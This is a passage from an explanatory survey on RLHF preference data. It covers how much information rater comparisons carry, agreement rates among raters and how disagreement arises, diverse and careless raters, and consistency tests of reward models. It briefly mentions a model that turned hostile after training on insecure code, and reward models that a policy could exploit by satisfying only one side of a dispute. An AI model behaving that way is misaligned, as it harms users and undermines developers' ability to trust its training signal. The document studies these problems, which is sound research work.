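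With p = 1 and a large budget, the policy can achieve at least about 71% of the limit. To do this, raters compare every pair in a group of about √(2M) answers, which ranks the whole group, and the policy chooses the best suitable member. Enough noisy labels give the same result, because each answer appears in many comparisons and the errors average out.

If K is large enough not to matter, the formula gives these limits:

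| Comparisons | Every answer suits every prompt (p = 1) | One answer in 100,000 suits a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 5.16σ | 1.97σ |
| 1 million | 5.39σ | 2.47σ |
| 3 million | 5.59σ | 2.87σ |
| 25 million | 5.95σ | 3.53σ |

With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 3 million raises the limit from 5.16σ to 5.59σ, or 8%. When comparisons rarely carry over from one prompt to another, the same increase raises the limit by 45%. Extra comparisons therefore help most in unusual situations, where the assistant has the least information to guide it.

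Aouad and colleagues tested the shape of this curve with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. For each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a small chat model wrote 600 answers, which they paired into 300 comparisons. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, adding prompts each time. They tested each reward model with best-of-N sampling on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score it reached.

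For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. But a curve based on log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better than √log M when the team added noise that changed about a third of the labels. With clean labels and the two larger reward models, statistical tests favoured √log M.

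The choice between the √log M and log M curves matters little for a developer, because under both, each doubling of the data adds only a little. Going from 300,000 to 25 million comparisons would bring 56% of the gain made between 600 and 300,000 under the √log M curve, and 71% under the log M curve.

The experiment supports the curve better than it supports the explanation. The test answers were all new, and the theory, taken literally, predicts no gain from answers nobody has compared. The theory applies only if each "answer" in the model represents a kind of answer that can recur in different words. The team fitted the curve's height and slope freely, so they didn't test the constants in the limit. The gold scores also didn't follow a normal distribution in the four prompts they examined.

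The larger gaps are that Aouad and colleagues didn't test human preferences or train a policy. They selected answers from a fixed pool or, in a second version, reweighted the pool to imitate the ideal result of reinforcement learning. Real training may fall short of that ideal. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the largest possible gain in reward for a given KL divergence. It reports that best-of-N sampling came close to that limit on safety and summarisation, while two common reinforcement-learning algorithms stayed well below it.

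### When people want different things

Every calculation so far has assumed one true ranking of the answers, or one true share of people who prefer each. A developer who wants the assistant to be as useful as possible on average also needs to know how strong people's preferences are, which a choice between two answers may not reveal.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as the rater's income or the instructions they received. One example in the paper is whether a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college should mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families.

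Suppose 80% of the students are well off and find mention of the grant a slight nuisance, which makes the answer 1 point less useful to each of them. For the other 20%, it makes the answer 20 points more useful. Mentioning the grant then adds 3.2 points per student on average, yet 80% of the comparisons favor the answer that leaves it out. If it added only 2 points for each of the poorer students, mentioning the grant would *lower* the average by 0.4 points, and the comparisons would look exactly the same. No algorithm can use the comparisons to tell the two cases apart, even with an unlimited number of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general.

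They also prove that, with unlimited comparisons of random pairs, the usual training makes a sufficiently flexible reward model rank answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. If hidden context only adds the same kind of random error to every answer, this ranking agrees with average usefulness. Careless mistakes therefore stop affecting the ranking as the data grow, but a disagreement like the one about the grant continues to affect it.

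The Borda count also depends on which other answers are included. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, so A wins. Now add C, a near copy of B that everyone finds slightly worse. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B now ranks first. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this problem as especially natural for language models, which can produce many versions of the same answer.

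Siththaranjan and colleagues found a similar effect in Anthropic's comparisons, where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for one trained on both kinds of data. They then trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer and ranked answers by the low end of the range. This cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Comparisons can thus show that people or their instructions conflict over an answer, even when they can't show whose preference should count for more.

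The Pell Grant example assumes that people always choose the answer they prefer. If they choose less consistently when they care less, as the Bradley–Terry model implies, their choices contain some evidence of how strongly they feel. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that this evidence is not enough to guarantee the highest average usefulness. In its model, each person assigns every answer a usefulness between 0 and 1 and chooses by a personal Bradley–Terry model, with a sharpness s that sets how strongly choices follow usefulness. The paper defines distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average usefulness to the average a method achieves.

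If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

when there are many possible answers. At s = 5, this is about 2.5. To see why, suppose that about 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 80% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority almost always picks the special answer, and the majority picks against it only about 62% of the time, because it cares so little. The two effects cancel, and every pair of answers splits close to 50–50. The special answer is worth 0.2 on average and the others 0.08, but the comparisons give no hint of which answer is special.

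RLHF and DPO can do worse than this minimum. When s is large, their distortion is at least about s, which is twice the minimum, and with a limit on KL divergence it can grow exponentially with s. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which nearly all comparisons involve a popular answer that the starting model hardly ever gives. Fitting those comparisons well leads the reward model to put two less popular answers in the wrong order. The KL limit keeps the policy from using the popular answer much, so it has to choose between those two. It is an open question whether RLHF can do this badly when the comparisons come from the starting model itself.

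Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the minimum. It looks for a policy whose answers would win at least half of their comparisons against any other policy within the KL limit, and it doesn't reduce preferences to a score. All these results describe worst cases, and real users may be far from them.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes a milder effect that doesn't require such a carefully built population. Under some simplifying assumptions, training on pooled comparisons weights each person's preferences by how unpredictable their choices are. On a single pair, someone who picks A half the time gets a weight of 0.25, while someone who picks A 95% of the time gets 0.0475. People surest of what they want therefore have less influence than they would in a plain average.

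Asking the same people more than once could recover some of the missing information. A single comparison from each of many people shows only how often an answer wins overall, but repeated comparisons show how consistently each person prefers it, and therefore how strongly. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) proves that the number of repetitions needed to rank chatbots by average usefulness grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in usefulness between any two chatbots. Averaging the standard estimates can take on the order of 1/Δ² repetitions, because those estimates are biased when each person makes few comparisons.

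Developers may struggle to use this result. Aiyer and Shao note that an early data set from Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes weren't repeats of the same comparison. Their proof also assumes that a person who sees the same pair again makes an independent choice. Most people would probably remember their first choice and repeat it, so the repetitions would add almost no information.

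### Whether a few kilobytes are enough

The usual reply to the information limit is that comparisons only have to choose among behaviours the model already learned in pretraining. Picking one character out of a million takes about 20 bits, which about 55 comparisons could provide at 0.36 bits each. Setting 1,000 traits to one of two values takes 1,000 bits, or about 2,750 comparisons. By this measure, a developer with a million comparisons has far more information than it needs.

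*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the reply. It measured how short a program can be and still score highly on a task with the help of a language model. The program could contain compressed training examples, a few extra parameters or a prompt. The tasks covered mathematics, translation and following instructions, and for some of them 151 kilobytes were enough for strong results. About 3.3 million comparisons at 0.36 bits each would carry as much information.

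However, Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured only the length of the finished program, and finding it may take much more data than the program contains. Models that had only been pretrained also often needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach their best scores, and much shorter programs were enough only after post-training. It would take about 22 billion comparisons to carry a gigabyte of information. The reply is therefore most convincing for a model that has already learned from demonstrations, each of which contains far more than one bit.

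This argument is a convincing answer to the information limit, but it helps less with coverage. Two characters can behave identically in every situation that raters compared and differently in the rest. Which of them the assistant becomes then depends on pretraining rather than on the raters. This is often harmless, because traits that go together in human writing tend to go together in what developers want. But there are exceptions, such as the model that turned hostile after learning to write insecure code.

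A pretrained model's knowledge does not restore the information lost by pooling comparisons. The model may well know that a grant matters more to a poor student than to a rich one, and a developer can use this knowledge by writing a principle that requires an AI judge to consider it. But the principle then determines the judgment, and the developer could have written it without collecting any comparisons.

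## How far the people who judge agree

The estimate of 0.36 bits per comparison was based on the assumption that two raters agree 73% of the time, which is close to what developers have measured. An agreement rate limits how accurate a reward model can appear when developers test it on single choices. Developers can't tell from the rate alone whether raters who disagree have made mistakes or want different things.

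### Measured agreement

Two raters who chose at random would agree on half of all comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who made InstructGPT's training comparisons agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who supplied no training data and took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The first group agreed less even though OpenAI had chosen its members partly for agreement with its own researchers' labels.

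The hired raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) agreed on 72% of comparisons between summaries. The project's researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so knowing exactly what the project wanted made little difference. Stiennon and colleagues thought that much of the disagreement came from difficult, subjective pairs. Agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs, to about 85%.

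More time per comparison doesn't seem to help much either. *WebGPT* (2021) describes a model that answered questions by searching the web. Its raters mostly had university degrees and spent about 10 minutes on each comparison, yet they agreed 73% of the time. If one rater called a tie and another chose an answer, that counted as half an agreement.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported the lowest agreement. The company's researchers and online workers agreed on only about 63% of some 320 comparisons. The team had let the workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, and had selected them for the quality of their conversations rather than their labels. The team suspected that the sample was unusually difficult, because their reward model scored several points lower on it than on the full test set.

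Later projects often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

When two choices are equally common, 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. The figures below come from finer scales and use a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. On a scale from 0 to 4, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1. These kappas therefore can't be converted back into percentage agreement.

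NVIDIA published figures from before and after filtering for two of its datasets. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) asked raters to score each answer separately. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) asked which of the same two answers was better and by how much. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) repeated this second method on a larger scale.

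| Data set | Kappa before filtering | Kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer2*, helpfulness scores | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | 0.489 | 0.878 |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | not given | 0.890 |

For the two preference sets, NVIDIA collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three closest to each other, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA and its vendor discarded about half of all annotations.

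Keeping only the judgements closest to each other raises measured agreement, even if raters choose at random. If five people toss coins to choose between two answers, at least three will always match, so keeping only those three gives perfect agreement. NVIDIA's filtering had a weaker effect, because many pairs had only three raters and the scale had more than two steps. The filtering may well produce better training data, but the 0.878 measures agreement only among the labels it kept, so the 0.489 is a better guide to how far people agree.

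### The ceiling on a reward model's accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs of answers with one label per pair. Even a model that always picked the better answer would be marked wrong where the rater chose the worse one by mistake, and when two people prefer opposite answers, no model can match both.

The agreement rate sets bounds on the best possible result. If a is the rate at which two raters from the same pool agree, the highest accuracy that any model can reach on single labels from that pool lies between

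$$a \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

For InstructGPT's raters, a is 72.6%, so the ceiling lies between 72.6% and 83.6%. It is 83.6% if all pairs are equally difficult and raters err independently, and it is 72.6% if everyone agrees on some pairs and opinion divides evenly on the rest.

InstructGPT's reward model correctly predicted the choices of the raters it had learned from 72.4% of the time. This could therefore have been the highest accuracy it could reach, or it could have had about 11 percentage points left to gain. We can't tell which from the agreement rate. More comparisons would have raised the measured accuracy only in the second case.

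A reward model can also be more reliable than the individual labels it was trained on. Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the workers did, even though it was trained only on the workers' choices. Training on many people's choices averages out some of their mistakes.

### Slips, unclear requests and taste

Raters disagree partly because they make mistakes, such as overlooking an error in a long answer, and partly because the instructions or the request can be read in more than one way. They also have different tastes and values. More raters can outvote a mistake and clearer wording can resolve an ambiguity, but neither removes differences in taste or values.

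In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgements behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four people, who could call it a tie. Raters preferred opposite answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures leave out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater considered one answer significantly better and at least one considered the other significantly better.

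The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded likely causes, of which a pair could have several:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

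In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long. In another, the user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a type of database. The two answers reflected different but reasonable readings of the request. In one, the chatbot described itself as a server, while the other answer imitated the server's command prompt.

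The table suggests that most disagreement isn't due to raters missing errors. It is weaker evidence that taste explains the rest, because the researchers inferred the causes afterwards. If someone judged a pair carelessly and one answer happened to be longer, the disagreement could be mistaken for a difference in taste about length. The people who sorted the pairs also agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

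Clearer instructions probably help raters agree. While collecting HelpSteer2, NVIDIA and its vendor clarified several points, including how to score helpfulness when a request is unclear, and kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. But during the same stage, the vendor removed raters who often disagreed with others, and the team kept only the three closest judgements, so it is unknown how much of the rise came from better instructions.

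Ratings may also depend on the vendor. For HelpSteer3-Preference, one vendor's raters mostly called an answer "better", while another vendor's raters, who handled languages other than English, stayed closer to the middle of the scale. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its raters to judge more firmly, and that the second vendor's prompts may have been easier, which would leave less difference between the answers.

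Instructions can also make raters agree about matters of taste. If a guide tells raters to prefer the shorter of two correct answers, disagreements about length will largely disappear from the data. The comparisons will then reflect the developer's preference, even though users may still disagree about length.

### What a majority vote can fix

If each rater independently picks the better answer 84% of the time, a majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

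$$0.84^3 + 3 \times 0.84^2 \times 0.16 \approx 0.93$$

Using the majority label from three raters instead of a single rater's label lowers the error rate from 16% to about 7%, at three times the cost. For training, the same money may be better spent on new pairs, because three single labels on separate pairs carry about 1.08 bits in total, while one majority label carries about 0.64. The extra raters are easier to justify for a test set, where a wrong label makes a good model look bad.

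In OpenAI's summarisation project, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. The majority's rate would have been about 78% if all errors were independent and all pairs equally difficult, and 72% if everyone had agreed on some pairs and been evenly divided on the rest. The result is much closer to what independent errors would produce. But it would look the same if 84% of people simply liked one kind of summary and 16% liked another, in which case the majority's choice would be more popular but not more correct.

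A majority vote can't remove a bias that raters share. Suppose raters like length so much that each picks the better answer only 40% of the time when it is the shorter one. In these cases, adding raters makes the label more consistent but more often wrong. A majority of three is right 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time.

Anthropic's workers probably shared a weakness of this kind, since they often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work, even though the company had told them that "lying isn't helpful". In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, though stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Shuffling the order would cancel out a preference for the second answer, but a preference for longer answers needs another remedy. HelpSteer2's raters scored length separately from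 helpfulness, and the correlation between the two scores was only 0.06, down from 0.26 in NVIDIA's previous set. The method may not explain the whole drop, because the answers in the two sets came from different models.

Majority labels also hide disagreement from the reward model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined scores. It predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between two answers when raters agreed on which was better, and 1.34 points when raters strongly preferred opposite answers. A policy trained against this model would receive almost as much reward for satisfying one side of a dispute as for an answer everybody liked.

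Training on every rater's label separately didn't solve the problem. The researchers were better able to tell disputed pairs from agreed ones with a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement as a sign of how strong a preference is, assuming that people agree more readily when one answer is much better. In simulations that used response times as the sign of strength, the method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data.

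### Who the raters have been

Shared biases are more of a risk when a few people make most of the comparisons. About 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT. WebGPT had 56, but five of them supplied about half of the data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) counts 115 people behind the 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's released data, an average of nearly 1,500 each. The work was probably divided much less evenly than that, since roughly 20 people had produced most of the early data.

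These groups were narrow in other ways. Anthropic recruited experienced workers in the United States on Mechanical Turk, because conversations from the general and international pools seemed worse. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 raters, all in the United States. NVIDIA didn't expect them to know other languages or programming, so it removed prompts that involved either.

HelpSteer3-Preference drew on more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. NVIDIA required relevant degrees for scientific questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for other languages. These raters should make fewer mistakes on difficult questions, but they aren't a sample of the public, and their expertise doesn't make their preferences about tone more representative.

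### Differences across people and countries

To study differences between people directly, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants talked with 21 models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". At the researchers' request, many of the conversations were about the participants' values or a controversial subject.

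The models' ranking depended on who was judging. One of Google's models ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. The ranking also depended on the subject. One small open model did well on controversial topics but poorly in ordinary conversation. Even random samples of 100 people produced noticeably different rankings, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance.

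Among participants in the United States, no model was the first choice of a majority. The most popular one won 45% of the time when it appeared with three others chosen at random. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. The most popular model may have lost some comparisons because people judged each model on one answer, and a good model sometimes gives a poor one. There is better evidence of real disagreement in groups of near-identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", because people still differed in what they preferred.

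Meta's study, by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, used fixed sets of answers. A polling company surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each sample to the country's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. Some sets of answers contrasted secular with traditional values, and others contrasted self-expression with economic and physical security.

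People differed widely within every country, so a separate assistant for each nation would still give many users answers they didn't prefer. The 21 models tested varied much less. In English, they all leaned towards secular answers and self-expression, and the range they covered matched only 41% of people's preferences.

This affects how to read agreement rates, because raters can only disagree about differences between the answers they see. If a user writes that they are struggling with a loss and both answers offer secular comfort, a religious rater and a non-religious one may choose the same answer. The data will then show agreement even though the two raters want different things. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no answer expressing traditional values, or none emphasising security.

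The remedy was to ask one model for four answers that represent diverse values. The team tested this by training models towards each set of values, with GPT-4o choosing the preferred answers. Models trained on the varied answers beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time, compared with only about half the time for models trained on ordinary answers. GPT-4o also judged which model won, so the experiment tests whether the comparisons can teach such a preference and doesn't measure how satisfied people would be.

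Meta used the same method to collect Community Alignment, a public set of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid raters in the five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least 10 people compared responses to each of 2,582 shared prompts, so developers can see how opinion divides on a particular request, which they couldn't learn from a single label.

### Careless and AI-assisted rating

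Some comparisons don't express the rater's judgement at all. In September 2026, Cox reported for the technology site 404 Media that contractors had lost work on OpenAI projects because they used AI to do it. He also described a contractor who chose answers at random or picked the worst one. These cases don't show how often this happens.

A few random choices lower the agreement rate only slightly. If careful raters agree 73% of the time and a tenth of all labels are random, overall agreement falls to about 69%. Raters could therefore agree around 70% of the time even if a good deal of the work was careless. Deliberately choosing the worse answer lowers accuracy twice as much as choosing at random. A careful rater is right 84% of the time, a random one 50%, and one who reverses careful judgements 16%.

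AI-assisted rating can raise agreement. Two contractors who paste the same pair into the same chatbot will usually get the same verdict, so they may look like unusually reliable raters. A developer that removes people for disagreeing with others could end up keeping them. It would then have paid for AI feedback and counted it as human, including any biases the chatbot has. Wang, Zeng and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers.

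Developers check raters' work in several ways. HelpSteer3-Preference allowed raters to search the web but prohibited AI tools, and required a short justification for every choice. Meta gave its raters attention tests and had people audit the raters' written explanations. A rater can ask a chatbot for the explanation as well as the choice, so these checks probably catch random clicking more easily than AI use.

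### Training raters to fit the algorithm

Developers can also try to make people judge in the way the training method assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* with a simple delivery game, in which participants compared two short paths of a vehicle across a grid. Because the researchers set the points for each outcome and taught them to the participants, they could check whether people's choices followed a particular rule.

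A person comparing two paths might favour the one that collects more points, or the one with better decisions, even if its reward comes later. These two rules can favour different paths when, for example, a vehicle picks up a coin while driving away from its destination. A reward model built on the wrong rule can misrepresent what the person wants.

The researchers first displayed the relevant totals beside each path, which moved choices towards the intended rule. A developer couldn't do this in practice, because they would already need to know the true scores. The researchers then taught people to work out the totals themselves, with 10 participants for each rule and 10 more without the training. The training also made choices fit the intended rule significantly better. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some settings.

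Closer fit didn't always produce a better reward model. Data from participants trained to judge decisions more often led to near-optimal play, but data from those trained to count points did not. When participants moved to a new game with different points, the training in counting points still had an effect, while the training in judging decisions had none. The researchers suspect that judging decisions was too tiring in an unfamiliar game, and participants reported more difficulty concentrating.

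Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the method to be most useful for long, multi-step tasks. When raters compare single answers, as they mostly do for chatbots, the rules largely coincide. Chat also has no known points to check a rater against, so training could make people more consistent without making their choices better reflect what they want. Raters may already adjust their choices without training. The paper cites experiments in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement when they believed their answers would teach a system, because they wanted it to learn certain norms.

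## Tests of consistency in reward models and assistants

Researchers can test a trained model much as developers test raters, by asking for the same judgement more than once. A consistent model gives the same judgement when a question's wording, order or format changes without altering its meaning, and it applies the same values across related cases. Consistent judgements can still be wrong, as can judgements that raters agree on.

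A reward model trained on only a few relevant comparisons can score answers inconsistently. It can learn to favor features that the preferred answers happened to have, such as a heading or a stock phrase, so rewording an answer changes its score. More comparisons would weaken the effect of these accidental features, but not a bias that runs through all the data. Most tests of consistency don't vary the number of comparisons, so they can find inconsistency without showing that a lack of comparisons caused it.

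### Reward models under rewording

RewardBench is a standard test of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench items in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged. Some alterations were mechanical, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and the answers. Others imitated ordinary variation, with typing errors, paraphrases by a language model, or translation into Spanish and back. The team mainly counted changes in ranking rather than scores, because stray quotation marks could reasonably lower both scores.

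All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy, and in many cases they did worse than random guessing. The losses were similar for small and large models. In RewardBench's mathematics items, the correct solution always gives its result in a box, while the wrong one always gives it under the heading "Answer". Swapping these formats could reduce accuracy from more than 95% to 73%, so part of the original success had come from recognising the box.

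Some of the alterations were designed to mislead, such as labelling every line of the correct program "bad" and every line of the wrong one "good". Ordinary paraphrasing usually did much less damage. The team also could not strictly guarantee that the automatic paraphrases kept the original meaning.

To see whether training could reduce the problem, Wu and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2 in three ways. One used ordinary training, another added automatic paraphrases of the answers as extra examples, and the third added a penalty whenever an answer and its paraphrase received different scores. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost on the altered items:

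| Type of item | Ordinary training | Paraphrases added | Penalty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 15.3 | 12.2 | 7.9 |
| Difficult chat | 16.6 | 12.9 | 8.7 |
| Safety | 9.2 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Mathematics and code | 20.7 | 18.2 | 15.8 |

All three models learned from the same human judgements, yet the penalty removed about half of the loss in chat and a quarter of it in mathematics and code. So a shortage of human judgements can't be the only cause, but it could still be one, since the model may learn something from the penalty that it would also have learned from many more judgements.

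The penalty made the model more consistent on safety items but less accurate. Its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.9% on the original items and from 75.3% to 73.1% on the altered ones.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) shows how much a test's format can affect reward models' scores. It tested five models on moral judgements, first in a format unlike the chat data they had learned from, and then with an added instruction that matched the task. On one set of items, the scores rose from between 0.42 and 0.59 to between 0.69 and 0.79, so the low scores mostly reflected the unfamiliar format. Training on another million comparisons of ordinary chat would probably do little to raise them, because those comparisons would not cover that format.

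In robotics, *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that models trained directly on reward data were much more consistent in their judgements under rewording than general-purpose models. This kind of feedback may improve consistency, but the two groups differed in other ways too, so the result doesn't isolate its effect.

### Disagreement between reward models

Reward models built for the same purpose can score answers to the same question differently. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading models to score answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tried every token in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 for models based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma. This let them find the highest- and lowest-scoring answers without guessing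 them in advance.

Two models from one developer gave very different results. The Gemma-based model scored forms of "love", "wonder" and "hope" highest, while the Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest. The lowest scores went mostly to words for violence and abuse in the Gemma-based model, and mostly to fragments of computer code in the Llama-based model.

The team then had the models rank more than 7,000 things, people and concepts from a website where volunteers choose between pairs of them. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between two reward models averaged 0.55. If ties are ignored, this means two models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, or (1 + 0.55)/2. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while another ranked "Sports bra" first.

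The models' rankings matched the volunteers' less closely, with a τ of 0.29, which means they ordered about 65% of pairs the same way. The volunteers ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. The volunteers weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures, so their ranking is a weak standard for what people value. Some differences are still worrying. The volunteers ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups appear disproportionately often in the rejected answers in harmlessness data. If so, more comparisons of the same kind would make the bias worse.

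Small changes in wording had little effect on the scores. Every model scored answers to "the best thing ever" much as it had scored answers to "the greatest thing ever". The models didn't simply reverse the order for "the worst thing ever", but this isn't necessarily inconsistent, because "Depends" is a reasonable reply to either question and a fragment of code is a poor reply to both.

Scarcity plausibly explains part of the disagreement, because ordinary comparisons of chat answers provide little evidence about whether "love" should score above "freedom". But scarcity alone would produce random differences, so it doesn't explain the study's other finding that models with the same base tend to resemble each other.

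### Values inherited from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed up that resemblance in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (individual goals such as success and freedom) and communion (relationships such as love and friendship). Across ten reward models and 54 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the researchers asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as it should if the scores reflect values instead of a general preference for certain words.

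The difference was already there before preference training. The pretrained versions of a small Llama and a small Gemma model showed the same pattern in the probabilities they assigned to the same words. The contrast between "freedom" and "love" also appeared in all 21 combinations of larger chat models compared across the two families, and it generally grew with model size.

To find out how much feedback it takes to remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a Llama with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma with 2 billion, using the same settings and comparisons for both. They used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from one collection and about 77,000 from another. The number of comparisons affected the results, while the choice of collection had little effect. They conclude that it takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the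 difference between the two base models.

This is the most direct evidence in this section that having few comparisons matters, because the researchers varied the number of comparisons while keeping the base models and the method the same. By this measure, Anthropic's 162,000 comparisons in 2022 would have been just enough, but the 40,000 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference would have been too few.

The threshold is approximate. Each run went through its comparisons twice, so runs with larger sets also had more training steps. In the run with 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed only until about a third of the way through training, and neither the remaining new comparisons nor the second pass closed it. The team also fixed the random seeds, so the results don't show how much the gap would vary by chance between runs.

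Other base models may need more comparisons. In a further test, the gap between Alibaba's Qwen and the other two models remained after more than 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models from other researchers, based on Llama and Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. Their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and it may have preserved its values as well.

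Agency versus communion is also only one contrast among many. One comparison can carry information about several values at once, so ten contrasts wouldn't necessarily need a million comparisons. But if a set contains few choices between, say, loyalty and fairness, training on it could leave the base model's leaning between them almost unchanged.

The finding is about reward models, but the KL penalty also keeps the assistant close to a starting model with similar leanings. The reward and the penalty can therefore push the assistant in the same direction, and neither comes entirely from the raters.

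### Assistants facing conflicting values

Developers also write guidelines, which raters and AI judges apply. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests where these guidelines don't settle what the assistant should do. The team included researchers from Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab.

The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, one of three language models wrote a request that forced a choice between the two values, plus two versions in which the user already leaned towards one of them. In one example, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will "definitely" halve the company's IT costs, with no caveats, so doing the task as asked conflicts with the interests of the business.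 After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests. They based their main results on a more varied subset of about 300,000.

Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each of the two values in a request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), then scored every answer on it. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger one as their measure of disagreement.

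At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, or about 73%. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000, or about 23%. These percentages don't describe everyday use, because the team designed the requests to be difficult. All twelve models are also at least a year old.

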